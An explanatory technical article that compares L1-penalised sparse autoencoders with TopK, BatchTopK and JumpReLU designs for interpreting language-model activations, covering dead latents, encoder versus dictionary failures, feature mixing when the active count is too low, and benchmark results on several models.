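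A linear encoder needs large weights to respond strongly, but gradient descent probably keeps the weights moderate. Training may therefore push the inputs of latents that need large weights below zero and leave those latents dead.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. The paper calls the L1 code discontinuous, but if the solution is unique for every x, the code is continuous and only steep in places. The paper also doesn't prove that this steepness causes latents to die. It does prove a bound for its own design, which adds λ₂ times the sum of squared activations to the loss. In that design, the code can change by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as much as x. For the λ₂ of 0.0001 used on Llama 3.1 8B, that factor is about 35, so the guarantee allows more sensitivity than in the example with two similar columns.

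Their main comparisons are with TopK autoencoders trained without the auxiliary losses that usually revive dead latents. On synthetic data with very similar columns and about 16 active latents, 97.7% of the TopK latents were dead, against 40.9% in their design. On Llama, with about 32 active, 88.0% of the TopK latents and 55.4% of theirs were dead, but their autoencoder explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK. On Pythia-70M, their design had fewer dead latents than TopK with about 32 active, but more with about 16. The TopK autoencoders had no L1 penalty, so unstable L1 codes can't be the only cause of dead latents.

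### Stronger encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They scored each code by matching every true feature with a latent and averaging the correlations between the paired activations, so a perfect code scores 1.

First they trained the encoders to imitate the true codes, which tests them independently of the dictionary. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary and trained the encoders on reconstruction, the network with a hidden layer again scored higher, by nearly 10%. Starting from the standard encoder's code and then optimising it separately for each input scored highest.

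In the last comparison, every method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Solving an L1 problem for each input gave codes that scored over 10% higher than those of the other methods. The L1 solver and the network with a hidden layer both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the standard autoencoder's. The L1 solver's advantage in the codes was largest at sizes where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

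Part of this advantage may come from the L1 solver's ability to output negative activations rather than from the number of passes. The strengths came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU, as in the theorem, cannot output negative activations. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of encoder, because both end in the same activation function.

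The solver did not perform best on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three autoencoders with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. One instance of GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and another used the explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent. The interpretability score is the median F1 of those predictions.

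| Method | Relative squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Per-input solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The solver's larger error is hard to interpret, because it used about half as many latents per token. Its L0 also depends on a cut-off, because none of its activations was exactly zero and the researchers did not count those below 0.00001. They think the solver did poorly because they had not optimised it for this scale. In their synthetic experiments, a standard lasso algorithm had already beaten their gradient-based solver.

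The encoder with a hidden layer did well on both error and interpretability, which is evidence against the idea that only a simple encoder produces understandable latents. However, the explanations were based on each latent's ten strongest activations, so weak activations, where a one-pass encoder is most likely to make mistakes, had little influence on them.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

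A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from a dictionary with the wrong columns. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these two causes on synthetic data with non-negative strengths. They showed that the problem was solvable by running FISTA with the true dictionary. They then compared this baseline with several kinds of sparse autoencoder and with an alternating method, which uses FISTA to find the codes and then refits the dictionary. They used the same kind of correlation score as O'Neill and colleagues.

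With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the alternating method, which learned its dictionary with a solver, scored about 0.5 after training on 100 vectors and 0.98 after training on 1,000. ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 vectors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then froze each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. In most cases the codes scored between 0.15 and 0.4, about the same as before, though they should have improved greatly if the encoder had been the main problem. The alternating method scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. They conclude that the dictionary is the main failure, because an exact solver cannot compensate for columns that point in the wrong directions.

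This explains the frozen-dictionary result, but some of their other measurements are less clear-cut. At 100 features, the TopK dictionary was good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true columns, and FISTA scored about 0.87 with it. TopK's own codes scored no more than about 0.45 in the experiment on the amount of data, which also had 100 features, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part there.

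The choice of λ also mattered. FISTA ran with λ = 0.1, whereas the autoencoders had trained with a coefficient of 0.0001. At 5,000 features, a better λ raised FISTA's score on the frozen ReLU dictionary to about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the autoencoder's own encoder. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored about 0.95, so most of the gap still came from the dictionary.

That small training coefficient weakens the case against L1 autoencoders in particular. With 100 features, the ReLU autoencoder activated about 90% of its latents when only 10% of the features were present, so it was barely sparse. A stronger penalty might have given a much better dictionary, as in Conjecture's experiment.

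With 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor the alternating method found the right directions, and the average cosine similarity to the true columns was only about 0.2 to 0.35. With 10,000 features, the alternating method's average similarity fell to about 0.3.

A larger encoder can still fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. In a toy example with three features in a plane, Barin-Pacela and colleagues left one pair of features out of the training data. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made its codes nearly perfect for the other two pairs, but it still encoded the missing pair using combinations from training. A per-input solver with the right dictionary avoids this failure because it doesn't learn which features usually occur together.

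### Probing real activations

Nobody knows the true codes for a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the learned codes by training simple classifiers, called probes, on them to predict labels such as the topic of a news article, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over eight datasets.

| What the probe received | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
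|---|---|---|
| Codes from the alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Codes from a sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| The activation vector itself | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the solver's codes gave higher accuracy than the autoencoder's on all eight datasets, and higher accuracy than the raw activation vectors on six. The Gemma autoencoder was a TopK model, so this result doesn't compare an L1 solver with an encoder trained with L1. The two methods also learned different dictionaries, and the accuracies don't show how much of the 1.16-point difference comes from the dictionary and how much from the encoder.

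Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the result as evidence that a solver is practical with 16,384 latents and that the methods rank in the same order as on synthetic data. The experiment doesn't test unfamiliar combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

The solver's codes score only 0.17 points higher than the raw vectors on both models. The probe on the raw vectors is linear, so for these labels a linear reading captures nearly everything the solver's codes provide. Broad categories such as the language of a text are probably among the easiest features to read. The difference could be larger for features that are weak or often overlap with stronger ones.

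### Could a solver be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features the language model cannot use. A neuron in the next layer also takes a weighted sum of the activation vector and applies a simple nonlinearity, so it has the same limits as an encoder latent. In the plane, no such neuron can correctly classify all four vectors on the vertical line by whether they contain the first feature. A solver can, but its result may show only what is mathematically recoverable from the vector, not what the model responds to.

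If a language model reads each of its features with a single neuron, it has to keep the features far enough apart for a linear reading to work. One encoder pass could then find them too, provided training found the right weights, and the L1 solver would add little. The choice between encoder and solver matters most for features that no single neuron can read.

O'Neill and colleagues think limiting the encoder to one pass is too strict, because the activations result from many rounds of computation. They cite the high interpretability scores of their encoder with a hidden layer, but a latent can be easy to explain without affecting the model's output.

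Several later layers might also together read a feature that a single neuron cannot. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can carry out iterative decoding like LISTA's. Transformers could therefore store features more densely than one encoder pass can separate. The proof doesn't show that real language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection to how they work speculative.

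The worry applies more to the codes than to dictionary learning. Researchers could learn the dictionary with a solver, whose better codes may lead to better columns, and then train a one-pass encoder for the finished dictionary. That encoder would still detect only the features that can be read in a single pass.

Intervening on the language model, as Chanin and colleagues did for feature absorption, would show whether the model uses the features that a solver detects and an encoder misses. Probing accuracy and interpretability scores cannot show this, because probing measures what information a code contains and interpretability scores measure how easily someone can describe it.

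## Training with L1 compared with fixing the count directly

When training learns the dictionary as well as the codes, the L1 penalty no longer guarantees a global optimum, but it keeps two practical advantages. Gradient descent can use its slope, and the number of active latents can vary between tokens, so that a complicated token might have thirty and a simple one five. Newer designs offer both advantages without L1. Some limit the number of active latents directly, and others add a penalty for each active one.

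### Keeping the largest activations

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the L1 penalty and trained on reconstruction error alone. Their encoder computes an input for each latent as usual, then keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. If four latents have inputs of 2.1, 0.4, 1.3 and −0.2 and k is 2, the code is (2.1, 0, 1.3, 0). This is the TopK activation function, which Makhzani and Frey had used in autoencoders in 2013. Nothing pushes the surviving activations down, so there is no shrinkage. Researchers can also choose L0 in advance instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

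TopK uses the same k for every token, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents per token. Suppose a second token gives the same four latents inputs of 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest inputs across both tokens, so the first token has three active latents and the second has one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the rest of its batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations consistently better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

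A latent that never ranks among the largest gets no gradient and stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. L1 training has the same problem. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

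### Putting a price on each active latent

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold θ. The activation equals the latent's input z if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these autoencoders to minimize the reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty c for each active latent.

As with the count, only the average over many vectors has a useful slope. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off for vectors whose z was just above θ. For each of these vectors, the penalty falls by c but the reconstruction error rises. If the latent's column is orthogonal to the other active columns and z is the feature's true strength, the two effects balance when θ equals the hard-thresholding cut-off, √(2c).

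The size of the slope also depends on how many vectors have a z close to θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this from the vectors in each batch whose z falls within a window around θ. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy and a wide one makes it biased. They scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and found that a width of 0.001 worked well across several models.

In this design, the penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and the dictionary learn from the reconstruction error alone, as with TopK. An L1 penalty also affects the encoder weights. A recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 lets the penalty's gradient reach the other weights too. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the recipe replaces the count with a smooth function, which is tanh(4h) for an activation h when the dictionary columns have length 1. The function is 0.38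 for an activation of 0.1, 0.96 for 0.5 and almost 1 for anything above 1, so it penalises strong activations hardly more than moderate ones.

### Early comparisons on language models

Gao and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders with ReLU autoencoders trained with L1 on GPT-2 Small, using 32,768 latents. TopK had a lower reconstruction error at the same L0, and the difference grew with the number of latents. Replacing the model's activations with TopK reconstructions also worsened its predictions less than using the ReLU reconstructions did.

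They then tested how much of this lead came from shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and adjusting only their strengths, a test Bal later repeated. The adjustment raised the L1 activations on average but not the TopK ones. It closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also have chosen better latents or learned better directions.

Gao and colleagues tested for features directly, because lower error doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found better features. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. TopK generally scored better than L1. However, the test used the input to each latent's activation function, so it doesn't show that the latent is active at the right times.

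To compare interpretability, they used an automatic method that describes each latent with short token patterns. At a similar L0, the patterns covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK has fewer spurious activations. The method can only describe simple patterns, so it may miss latents that respond to more abstract properties.

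Reconstruction scores can also overstate how well an autoencoder preserves a model's performance. Replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the largest autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 98.2% of the benefit of having that layer's output instead of zeros. But GPT-4's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

The JumpReLU experiments by Rajamanoharan and colleagues provide less evidence about L1, because they didn't include the standard L1 autoencoder. The closest comparison was with Gated autoencoders, which apply L1 only to the choice of latents. The team trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at nine places in Gemma 2 9B, on 8 billion tokens each. At the same L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better than Gated, and at least as well as TopK. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs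 similarly interpretable.

JumpReLU and TopK had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. One possible reason there were more of them is that L1 penalizes frequent strong activations much more than a penalty on the count does. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but that could be as many as 78 latents, which would add about 8 or more to the average L0.

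### Do better reconstructions mean better features?

A small experiment tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known features in OthelloGPT, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The features were the 180 combinations of a square and its state (empty, allied piece or enemy piece). Simple linear classifiers can read nearly all of them from the model's activations. The experimenter counted the features that an individual latent could detect with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

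| Training method | Board features detected |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Smoothed version of the count | 38 |
| Leaky top-k | 45 |

Each figure is for the best autoencoder found with that method, and the experimenter tuned the newer methods partly by guesswork, so they didn't consider the results strong evidence for replacing L1. An earlier run with the same L1 coefficient had detected 33 features, so TopK's 34 is no clear improvement. The best autoencoder with a smoothed count was hardly sparse, with about a third of its activations above 1. Leaky top-k, which caps the weaker activations at a small value instead of setting them to zero, may have done well because it left no dead latents, whereas TopK left many.

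Dead latents also mattered in an experiment on GPT-2 Small with a different smoothed count, which replaced each activation h in the penalty with h/(h + 0.2). A second penalty discouraged latents from dying. One autoencoder trained with both penalties had 30% less reconstruction error and a 6% lower L0 than an L1 autoencoder. Without the second penalty, at least half the latents died and the error was several times higher. Combining the second penalty with L1 gave a similar error but about twice the L0. The experiment didn't measure how well the autoencoders recovered known features.

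Bal measured reconstruction and feature recovery in his 2026 audit. He trained autoencoders with 128 latents on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some dictionary column was at least 0.9. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
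| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

With about four active latents, TopK had lower error than L1 and recovered more features. With nine or more, its error was five to ten times lower, but it recovered no more features than L1. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so an average of only 1.1 were active at once. The extra latents helped both methods reconstruct the vectors without finding the underlying features.

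When Bal retrained the TopK autoencoder with k = 4, recovery was again 100%, with a matching column for all 22 features, but two of the features never activated their matching latent when present alone. The network had stored each of these two features in the opposite direction to another feature, and a single latent matched both features in the pair but responded to only one.

In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five autoencoder designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. They adjusted the L1 coefficient automatically during training so that L1 autoencoders reached the same L0 as the others. Matching Pursuit, a greedy method that fixes the count exactly, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse, apparently because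 it was using accidental overlaps between features to fit the data.

### When the count is too low

Researchers who fix the count still have to choose the right number. In the earlier experiments from *Sparse but Wrong*, a limit slightly below the true count made latents mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that this can happen with only two features.

Suppose the features are orthogonal and have strength 1 when active. The autoencoder has two latents, but only one can be active per input. Its encoder weights equal its dictionary columns, and it has no biases. Start with the correct dictionary and tilt the first column towards the second feature by an angle φ. When the first feature appears alone, the squared error rises from 0 to sin²φ. When both appear, the first latent turns on and the error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2φ. If these two cases have probabilities P₁ and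 P₁₂, the average squared error is

P₁ sin²φ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2φ)

A small tilt adds about P₁φ² to the error and removes about 2P₁₂φ, so a small enough tilt lowers the error however rarely the features appear together. If each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, the best tilt is about 6°. If P₁ and P₁₂ are both 0.4, the best tilt is about 32° and lowers the average error from 0.4 to 0.15.

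A second theorem covers any number of orthogonal features. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum for a TopK autoencoder of this kind. So if the count averages 11 but sometimes reaches 15, training with k = 11 moves away from the correct dictionary. Setting k to 15 would avoid this, but when columns overlap it would allow false activations on inputs with fewer active features.

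The theorems don't fully explain the experiments. They predict that a latent will take on a positive share of another feature even if the two are independent. In the experiment with five features, latents took on a positive share of a positively correlated feature, a negative share of a negatively correlated one, and none of an independent one. The theorems leave out biases, which could explain the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents miss, so tilting a latent's decoder column toward or away from that feature helps only if the missed amount is above or below average when the latent is active.

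Negative shares would be especially troublesome in language models, where most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry whose direction includes a negative share of the direction for Harry Potter.

A limit that is too high also causes mixing, but it did less damage in the larger test, which had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was wrong. Training that started at 20 and gradually lowered the limit to 11 found the correct features. Training that started at 2 and raised it to 11 did not fully recover.

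Plotting reconstruction error against L0, the usual way of comparing methods, can lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. At every L0 tested below 11, the trained autoencoder had a lower error than one with the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for an indirect sign of the true count that would work in language models. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary columns, because latents that share a mixed-in feature have more similar directions. In the test with 50 features, this similarity was lowest at the true count. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best when L0 was near 200. Most public autoencoders with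 a listed L0 are below 100, so many of them may be mixing features.

The two signs agree, but neither measures mixing directly. Classifiers could also do worse at a low L0 because too few latents are active to carry the information, even if their directions are right. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so the similarity is more useful for ruling out very low counts than for finding the right one.

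A single limit may not suit every latent either. In another layer of Gemma, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, lost less classification accuracy than BatchTopK at high L0.

A penalty on active latents may also make it easier to find the right count. In the test with 50 features, JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a wide range of penalty coefficients came close to the true count of 11. L1 has a similar property in the ideal case of known, orthogonal columns and no noise, where every λ below the weakest feature's strength leaves exactly the right latents on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test L1, which also rewards merging features, and this could remove the advantage when the dictionary is learned.

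### What researchers train now

By January 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published alternatives to the standard L1 autoencoder. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose TopK because L1 only approximates the count of active features (L0), shrinks activations and makes L0 hard to set. Google DeepMind's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, recommends JumpReLU over Gated autoencoders because it performs better and takes less compute to train. In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

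These publications don't establish which method the companies now use internally, but academic researchers still train L1 autoencoders for comparison. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes them alongside BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It uses six L1 coefficients, but only two target counts, 80 and 160, for each of the other designs. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares L1 with TopK and BatchTopK on a vision model. It trains all three with Matryoshka losses, so L1 can be combined with newer training methods. Chaudhry and colleagues' 2026 design keeps the L1 penalty and adds a squared one.
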